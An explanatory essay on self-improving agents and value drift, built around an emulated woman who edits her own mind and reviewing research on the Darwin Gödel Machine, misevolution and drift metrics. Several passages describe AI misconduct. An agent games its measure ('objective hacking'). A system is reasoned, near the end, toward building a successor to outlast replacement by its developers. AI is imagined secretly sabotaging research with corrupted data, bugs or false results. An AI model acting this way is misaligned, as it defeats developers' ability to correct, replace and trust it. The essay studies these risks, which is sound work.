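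She has some defences. She chooses the situations after making the save, so the copies don't remember them. She could also tell both copies that the trials are over and keep watching. But this works only if a copy can't find a flaw in the simulation, and an edit that makes it cleverer also makes it better at finding flaws.

### A machine that tests its own changes

Some AI systems already improve themselves by trial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests on programming tasks. The system produces coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agents rewrite only this code, while the language model stays fixed.

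The machine keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each round, it picks an agent to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new agent attempts 10 to 200 tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

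After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers compared the machine with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the machine kept only its latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that accepts only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

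When the researchers gave both agents a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks and the first agent solved 19 per cent, so the gains didn't come only from fitting the test. But with 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about 3.5 points, so trials of this size can't reliably detect small improvements or declines.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the machine to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote a convincing report of a program's test results without running the tests. The researchers' software inserted a marker whenever the model really used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. But in one case an agent satisfied the measure without solving the problem,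 which Zhang, Hu and colleagues call objective hacking. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, so the researchers hid it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that also keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

The Darwin Gödel Machine measured only how well its agents program. The researchers ran the agents in isolation, reviewed their changes and found no sign of malicious behaviour. But an agent could have become less honest in ways that didn't affect its code without lowering its score.

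### Good agents can have poor descendants

The archive favours high-scoring agents, on the assumption that a good programmer will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the correlation between each agent's score and the best score among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

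| Prediction based on | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Agent's own score, SICA (a similar system) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Pooled scores of the agent's family | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. An agent's own score therefore accounts for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in how good its best descendant is.

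The pooled score combines the passes and failures of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 30 of 90, while agent B passes 3 of 10 and its descendants pass 57 of 90. A has the higher pass rate on its own, but its family has passed 35 per cent of its tests, while B's family has passed 60 per cent. The researchers calculated the correlations without the results most closely tied to the descendant they were trying to predict, because including them would have made the prediction look better than it was.

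The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses this pooled score to choose which agents to modify. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, it reached 34, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 for SICA. The lead is small, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The weak correlation, which appeared on both sets of tasks, is stronger evidence.

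Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that knowing the true potential of every agent's family would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine, if only the final agent matters. The woman can't accept that condition, because she has to live as every version in between. Still, the result gives her a reason to let an edited copy keep editing itself in isolation for several generations, and to examine its descendants before she adopts the first edit. The experiment measured programming skill, so it doesn't show whether a kind copy would have kind descendants.

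### Measuring drift in self-improving systems

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm instead of skill in agents that improve by interacting with their surroundings. They called changes that an agent's designers didn't intend "misevolution". They found that agents' safety training could weaken as they accumulated memories, and that agents could introduce security holes when they made and reused tools. These problems also affected agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

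These findings concern unsafe behaviour, which can get worse even if an agent's values stay the same. For example, an assistant might remember that giving refunds led to high ratings and start giving them to people who aren't entitled to them. It may still want satisfied customers as much as before. The woman accepts ordinary observations by default, but this kind of failure suggests that a long trial should also test what a copy does after it has built up memories of its own successes.

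Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to put a number on drift. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, answer 189 questions and then revise its answers for up to 20 cycles, with feedback from each cycle going into the prompt for the next. Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answers with the original ones in four ways:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the overall spread of answers + 0.21 × change in layout + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

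Each part of the index is a distance calculated from the text. To compare meaning, the program turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The researchers set the weights using a small sample of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not, and treated an index above 0.44 as a warning.

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Broken constraints |
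|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the constraint violations were fabrications. The model therefore improved least and violated the most constraints on the task closest to a value people care about.

The low drift scores are harder to interpret. The system stops revising an answer when the index passes its limit, which helps to keep the average down. The researchers expect that the same model would have drifted more without the safeguards, but they didn't test this. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent.

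A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in text. It can rise when the model corrects a mistake. It can also miss an important change, such as from "I would return the wallet" to "I would never return the wallet". The two sentences have nearly the same words and layout, and programs that compare meanings often rate such pairs as similar. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model already had bad values, staying close to it would not be reassuring.

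### Why a failure can outlast its discovery

Finding a fault doesn't help the woman if she keeps running the faulty version. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in programs that need permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and each new version had to pass a full set of tests.

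A program can save money by storing a permission and checking it again only when its version number changes. Such a program can pass every test. After four generations, the researchers changed the conditions so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Withdrawing that grant didn't change the version number, so the cheaper program kept acting without permission. The original program, which checked every time, was still correct.

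The researchers ran 72 series of edits, 24 with each of three editing models. The change in conditions exposed unauthorised actions in 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by not doing things they were allowed to do, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All the original programs also stayed correct, so the new conditions would not have caused the failures without the edits.

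What happened next depended on which programs the system tested again:

| Retested after the change | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program used as the basis for edits | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program in use | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In another experiment, the researchers used parts of existing self-improvement systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 series, the system kept running the same unsafe program until the hundredth round, even though its archive contained a correct one. The unsafe program still had the high score it had earned before the conditions changed. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 series ended with programs that were correct on the standard tests. On new combinations of events, 43 of the 48 programs were fully correct and 3 were unsafe.

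A failure can also survive when every proposed replacement fails too. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposals failed the tests. A system that rejected the proposals and kept its current program stayed unsafe in all 14, while one that went back to the original program was safe in all of them. Editing the original also worked better than editing the faulty program. Starting from 42 faulty programs, six generations of edits to the faulty code left 14 unsafe, while six generations of edits to the original left one. The size of this advantage varied between editing models.

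Cautious systems still benefited from editing. In a larger comparison, systems that fully tested each version, or fell back on an earlier one that still passed, ended with correct programs that cost on average over 43 per cent less to run. That figure excludes the cost of testing. The experiments also assume a correct original, clear rules and reliable tests. They measured obedience to rules about permission, and the woman has no comparable set of rules for kindness.

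### When the checker goes out of date

A checker can become unreliable even if nobody changes it. As with the woman's review of proposed edits, a larger share of its passes are wrong when a larger share of the cases it checks are bad, even if it is no more likely than before to pass a bad case or reject a good one.

The checker's error rate can also rise. Luo and colleagues give the example of an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object, which can miss whatever its sensors don't detect. If the robot learns from the check, the check's mistakes become part of the robot's behaviour. Grippers also wear and sensors lose their calibration, so a check that used to work may stop working.

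The woman's tests can become outdated in the same way. Even if a copy kept every promise while her friend was one person, that doesn't show what it would do now that the friend has become three. She should regularly give her checker some cases whose answers she already knows, including recent ones, and count how many bad cases it approves.

### Testing what a copy values

These experiments measured programming skill, unsafe behaviour, changes in text or obedience to rules, but none directly measured what an agent values. Pu and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider research, where studies of systems that reuse a revised method of improvement examine gains in ability more directly than whether constraints and human control survive.

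To test values, the woman needs situations in which a copy has to give something up. Suppose each trial measures how many hours of its own work a copy would sacrifice to help a stranger. From this she estimates the weight the copy gives to other people's interests, on the earlier scale where her present concern is 1. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.2, and she runs n trials with an edited copy and n with an unedited one, the typical error in the difference between their averages is

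0.2 × √(2/n).

To detect a change reliably, she might want it to be three times this error, which means that

n = 2 × (0.6 / change)².

The earlier example of gradual drift had a bias of 0.000001 per edit. She would need about 720 billion trials with each copy to detect that in a single edit. Occasionally comparing herself with her original takes far fewer trials. After 40,000 edits, the bias adds up to 0.04, and 450 trials with her present self and 450 with a copy restored from the original save would be enough to show that her concern had fallen, though not whether bias or chance was responsible.

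The hours a copy gives up for strangers show how it behaves, but they don't establish that it cares about them. A copy that had stopped caring could give up just as many hours because it wanted the original agent to adopt the edit.

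## How should an agent structure its caution?

No test can prove to the emulated woman that an edited copy still cares about other people, but she can arrange her checks so that she is unlikely to lose everything if one of them is wrong. No single work sets out a full procedure, so the one below combines ideas from several.

### A procedure for accepting changes

1. She classes the change by how well she can judge it. A move to an equivalent chip has a known correct result, while an edit to her motives alters the feelings she would judge it with.
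2. She rejects the change unless she has positive evidence that it is safe enough to be worth making.
3. She alters one thing at a time.
4. She writes down beforehand what she expects the change to do, and what it should leave alone.
5. She keeps her original self on a machine that no later version can write to, and gives it the power to refuse.
6. A checker that the edited version can't alter compares the result with her predictions.
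7. She waits before making another change.
8. She stops when the changes she has accepted have used up the total risk she allowed herself at the start.

The class of a change determines how much work the other steps will take. A change with several parts belongs in the class of the part that is hardest to assess, so a new memory chip that also filters what the agent recalls counts as an edit to the agent's attention.

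An agent should presume that a change is harmful until it has good evidence otherwise, because most alterations to a working mind are probably bad. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that most experiments on an emulation's software would leave it impaired or mentally ill. If most proposed edits are harmful, a large share of those that pass the agent's review will be harmful too, so the agent needs a reason to expect an edit to be safe in addition to passing test results.

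Edits made together can hide each other's faults. Suppose one edit lowers her patience by a tenth and another raises it by a tenth. Tests of her patience will show no change. If she later removes the second edit because it gives her headaches, she will become less patient and will probably look for the cause in the wrong place. Ten edits, each kept or removed, give 1,024 combinations, far more than she could test. Some parts of a brain have to change together, and she should treat those edits as one change that is harder to judge.

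Written predictions also test her understanding. If an edit to her memory makes her unexpectedly cheerful, she should be wary even though she likes the result, because the edit has done something she didn't foresee. Her record of predictions also shows how far she can trust her estimates of risk. Suppose she gives each of 20 independent predictions a 90 per cent chance of being right, and only 12 are. If her estimates were sound, she would get 12 or fewer right only about once in 2,400 attempts, so she should assume that her estimates of risk are also too low.

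A saved file can restore the woman, but it can't object to changes while it sits in storage. Somebody has to wake the original, show it what the current version is like, and act on its answer. To enforce a refusal, the original also needs control of something that later versions depend on, such as the lease on their hardware.

A checker has to evaluate each new version from scratch, because a guarantee about the method that produced one version may not hold for the next. Pu and colleagues point out that a system that revises its own method of improvement may relax its standards for accepting changes, or try kinds of change that it used to rule out. The checker should also keep some of its tests secret, so that nobody can design an edit to pass them.

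How long she should wait depends on how slowly faults appear. If a fault takes m months to appear on average, and is equally likely to appear in any month until it does, the chance that she has seen it after t months is

1 − e^(−t/m).

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault caused by an edit, an agent has to wait about three times the average delay before such a fault appears. It won't know the delay for a new kind of edit, so it should use the delay from the slowest comparable case it knows of. If it runs faster than normal, it should wait longer by its own clock, so that its friends also have time to notice a fault.

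The last step limits the risk of the whole series. Suppose she allows herself a 5 per cent chance of ever losing her values and, for each change she accepts, subtracts the highest risk she finds plausible. If she has judged those risks correctly, her total risk can't exceed 5 per cent. If she added each change's share back after it went well, she could accept a 1 per cent risk a thousand times, and would almost certainly lose her values along the way.

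She may have reason to stop sooner. Sahoo and colleagues had a model revise its answers repeatedly, and they ended a series at the first of several signs, including too much drift or three cycles in a row with almost no improvement. They found that early cycles brought improvement with little drift and later ones brought more drift, and they suggest a limit of five to seven cycles. Their small study doesn't show how many times a mind can safely be edited, but once her edits stop bringing any real benefit, further edits only add risk.

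### Three changes

Suppose the woman starts with an allowance of 5 per cent and has three changes in mind.

Her processor is wearing out, and she wants to swap it for an equivalent one. She predicts that the new chip will produce the same states from the same inputs. She replays a recorded day on both chips, and a friend's computer compares the results. If the new chip is also faster, she runs it at the old speed first so she can judge the swap and the speed-up separately. A week of testing is long enough to reveal most faulty chips. She puts the risk at no more than 0.01 per cent and accepts.

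She also wants to extend her memory by connecting extra storage directly to her recall. She predicts that she will remember more names and mention old quarrels no more often than she does now. She makes the change to one copy of herself and runs it and an unedited copy through the same three months. The edited copy remembers 95 names out of 100 instead of 70, but it mentions old quarrels 40 times, compared with 15 for the unedited copy. This contradicts her prediction, so she rejects the change. She then tries storage that she has to consult on purpose, like a diary. It gives her most of the benefit, and old quarrels still come up only about 15 times. She allows 1 per cent for it and has 3.99 per cent left.

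Finally, she volunteers at a clinic where other people's pain exhausts her, and she would like to feel it less. On the forum LessWrong, a writer called erratio imagined a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing any of his other values. Gandhi would still refuse it, because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now abhors. The woman's other values might survive her edit too, but her empathy moves her to act on several of them.

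She can write a prediction for this edit, such as a third less distress and no fewer hours spent helping, but a copy that had stopped caring could meet the prediction on purpose. If she can't honestly put the risk below 20 per cent, the edit exceeds her whole risk allowance and she should refuse it. She can still look for the same benefit in other ways. She could work shorter shifts, which would lose her only time, and a friend could take over the patients who upset her most.

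### Why the original has to set the limit

Most of the woman's edits will follow earlier ones, so she also has to decide which version of herself to compare the result with. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the danger of comparing with the latest version. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be a pacifist with 99 per cent of his reluctance, and the money could save lives. He would also take five such pills and stop at 95 per cent.

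But after five pills, Gandhi has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but he cares a little less about pacifism, and dropping to 90 per cent seems fine to him. If he is comfortable losing another five points each time, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

We can write this as a rule. Let v₀ be the strength of a value in the original and vₖ its strength in version k, with v₀ equal to 1. Suppose each version must stay within 0.05 of the one before:

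|vₖ − vₖ₋₁| ≤ 0.05.

After n versions, the value may have moved by as much as 0.05n, so 20 versions can remove it completely without breaking the rule. If each version must instead stay within 0.05 of the original,

|vₖ − v₀| ≤ 0.05,

the value can never fall below 0.95, however many versions there are.

Measuring change from the original isn't enough if the current version is allowed to set the limit. The 95 per cent Gandhi knows exactly how far he has come but no longer thinks it matters much. So the original also has to set the limit, and somebody who hasn't taken the pills has to enforce it. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The woman's friends could hold the lease on her hardware on similar terms.

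Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. Nothing is special about 95 per cent until Gandhi commits to it. For the woman, a fence at "no edits to sympathy" would be easier to defend than one at 95 per cent of her present sympathy, because her measurements have errors and a version of her at 93 per cent could always argue that the instrument was wrong.

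One of Alexander's readers suggested treating the whole slope as a single decision. If Gandhi can foresee that taking one pill will lead him to take them all, he should refuse the first, just as a recovering alcoholic refuses "just one drink". This is good advice for anyone who can't build a fence, but with a reliable friend to enforce one, Gandhi can collect $5 million and remain a pacifist.

A fixed limit around the original also blocks changes the original would welcome. If the woman studies insects and comes to care about them, she has moved away from the original. To allow for this, she could give an unedited copy of her original the same books and see whether it also comes to care about insects. If it does, the evidence probably explains the change. If it doesn't, her edits may have caused the change, and the limit should apply.

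### Going back to a saved state

Shulman describes emulations whose motives would hardly drift. They save their state regularly, and for each job they run a fresh copy from a chosen save and delete it after a short time. Before relying on a save, they can give its copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and inspect their software. Each copy therefore starts with checked motives and is deleted before those motives can change much. Shulman thinks a government could staff its whole police force and civil service this way.

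The method requires emulations who accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of them a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some people might accept deletion because they don't see it as death. He cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards yes, and slightly fewer leaned towards no. If the person does survive, being replaced by a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting what has happened since.

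Restoring a save erases everything that happened after it. Shulman applies this to treaty inspections, where rival states could let each other's inspectors go anywhere because the inspectors would be restored to an earlier state before they could carry secrets home. But by restoring a save, the woman would lose things she wants to keep, including friendships, promises and skills. She would also forget why she rejected an edit, and might propose it again.

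She could leave notes for her restored self. But if each week's notes take half an hour to read, two years of them take 52 hours, and reading notes can't give her a skill like playing the piano. Eventually she has to make a new save, as Shulman's emulations do once they have learned what a job requires. The new save includes whatever else has changed in her since the old one. Restoring therefore limits drift between saves, but drift can still build up from one save to the next. A save also preserves her faults. Shulman warns that a government of identical officials could uphold a liberal constitution or make an appalling tyranny permanent.

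Saved states are very useful to an original agent who has the power to refuse changes. If somebody wakes her from the same save each time, earlier arguments can't have worn her down. But she will know nothing about the years since the save, and she shouldn't have to rely on her successor for that information.

### What does waiting cost?

Caution carries its own risk, because the woman may need the abilities she is putting off. Suppose an upgrade has an 8 per cent risk of spoiling her values, and each year of study would halve that risk. Each year she waits, there is also a 0.6 per cent chance that she will be destroyed by something her upgraded self could have prevented.

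| Years she waits | Risk from waiting | Risk from the upgrade | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 4% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.01% | 5.8% |

The agent does best to wait three years before upgrading. After that, another year of study removes less risk than the delay adds. If she never upgrades, she has about a 45 per cent chance of being destroyed within a century, so refusing every change isn't safe either.

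Waiting helps here only because study makes the upgrade safer. If she can't think of anything another year would teach her, she should decide now. For the edit to her empathy, that means refusing until somebody finds a better way to judge it. Her answer could change if refusing would do enough harm. erratio asks whether it would be ethical to force the murder pill on Gandhi if a serial killer were hiding under his bed. Refusing the pill might get him killed, though by his own values he may still prefer to die.

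### Salib's case for refusing

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) expects capable AI systems to face the woman's problem and decline most improvements. He argues that an improved system would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI may threaten people: it would be more capable and might have different goals.

Salib argues that an AI system may not value what its training rewarded, so it could fail to pass on its values even if it trained its successor with the same reward formula. This limits an apparent advantage that AI systems have over people, the ability to copy that formula. Suppose training rewards a machine for making paperclips, and the machine comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is quicker and comes to value casting.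 The successor makes more paperclips, but the first machine regards this as a disaster because the successor doesn't value bending metal.

Salib describes a simple experiment in which something like this happened. Researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which took one key. There were always more chests than keys, so the system learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. A system's learned goals are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet read, so it can't simply copy them into a successor it trains.

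According to Salib, whether a system improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals.

| Order of the abilities | What the system does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without a pause | High |
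| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks that AI systems will usually gain easier abilities first, and that the easiest is recognising the risk of self-improvement. A system only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it has to understand this and also be an excellent AI researcher. Aligning the result is harder still, because few of the many ways to build a more capable system preserve its builder's goals. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

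He therefore expects the order "recognise, improve, align" and predicts that progress will level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. He also argues that the dangerous orders are less alarming than they look. If systems usually learned to align their successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than AI research, so people would probably solve it soon too.

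### Would the pause hold?

Salib treats alignment as a problem that a system either has or hasn't solved. The woman's procedure is to ask how large the risk is, which depends on the change. An AI system could decline to retrain itself but still accept the capacity gains that Salib's readers thought he had overlooked. One of those readers expected such gains to take a system well beyond human ability.

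Salib replies that even these gains have drawbacks. A large group of copies may behave in ways that none of its members intended, as companies and governments do. A system that wanted much faster hardware might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. These are reasons for a system to be careful with such gains, but not to reject all of them. His argument therefore supports pausing the changes that are hardest to judge, and progress might slow without levelling off.

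Another reader objected that caution would hold back the wrong systems. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can state that goal exactly and may be able to prove that a successor shares it. A system with something like human values can't, so it would have to go more slowly. This is a serious problem for agents designed around a simple formula, but less so for systems that learn their goals in training, because a system trained to make paperclips probably won't end up with such a simple goal. Salib says his own examples of learned goals are more coherent than real ones are likely to be.

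Solving alignment also doesn't make a system safe for people, because a system that can pass its goals on to its successor has no further reason to wait, whatever those goals are. In the first order listed in the table, a system may improve itself for years before it recognises any risk, so it could already be too powerful to control by the time it pauses.

The most careless systems may also be the first to improve themselves. Even if 99 systems out of 100 refuse to build a more capable successor, the hundredth may build one because it is careless about its goals or wrongly sure that its successor will share them. Some of Salib's defenders answer that any agent with goals will want to protect them, which assumes that the system has stable goals. A language model told to speed up a piece of software will probably do it without checking whether the software will help to train a rival.

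Competition can push even careful agents into taking risks. Shulman imagines an economy of emulations that doubles every few weeks. If a group stops growing for six months to check a change while a rival doubles every month, the rival grows 64-fold in that time. When a change makes workers more productive but also more likely to go mad or lose their values, groups that refuse it may become unable to pay for the computers they run on. Shulman thinks only very strong coordination, perhaps a single worldwide authority, could prevent this.

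Salib is more hopeful that AI systems could agree to wait. There would be only a few of them at first, and they might show one another their code so that each could see what the others intended. He also suggests that each system might prefer to wait if it were sure the others would too. This would make an agreement easier to keep, but a single careless system could still break it.

The strongest pressure may come from the developers. Salib notes that they tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose a system thinks it 90 per cent likely that its developers will soon replace it with one that doesn't share its goals. If building a successor first would raise its goals' chance of surviving from 10 per cent to 50, then under the same rule that required the woman to refuse an edit with a 20 per cent risk, this system should build the successor despite the 50 per cent risk.

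### Who decides now?

In 2026, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, but people decide whether to build them. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Anthropic used its own models to help produce this figure, so it isn't independent of the systems it describes. Leading a project also doesn't include deciding whether the company should build a more capable model.

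It is hard to say how much this speeds up the work. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code on average as before they used coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

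In November, METR, an outside nonprofit, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR based its estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that the pace could rise further by default. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others develop AI faster.

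These reports don't refute Salib, because his prediction concerns systems that choose whether to improve themselves. He explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. But the reports show that the pause he predicts wouldn't protect anyone at present, because a developer can go on to the next model whether or not the current one would have agreed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was himself calling for the industry to slow down.

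A system that did want to stop its developers might do it secretly. Salib suggests that AI systems might save people from building something dangerous by corrupting a research team's data, adding bugs to its code or producing false results that lead nowhere. But the developers couldn't tell a system that was protecting them from one that was protecting its own goals, and either would make their tests of the next model worthless. The woman's original doesn't need to sabotage anything, because she can refuse openly and her friends will act on her refusal.
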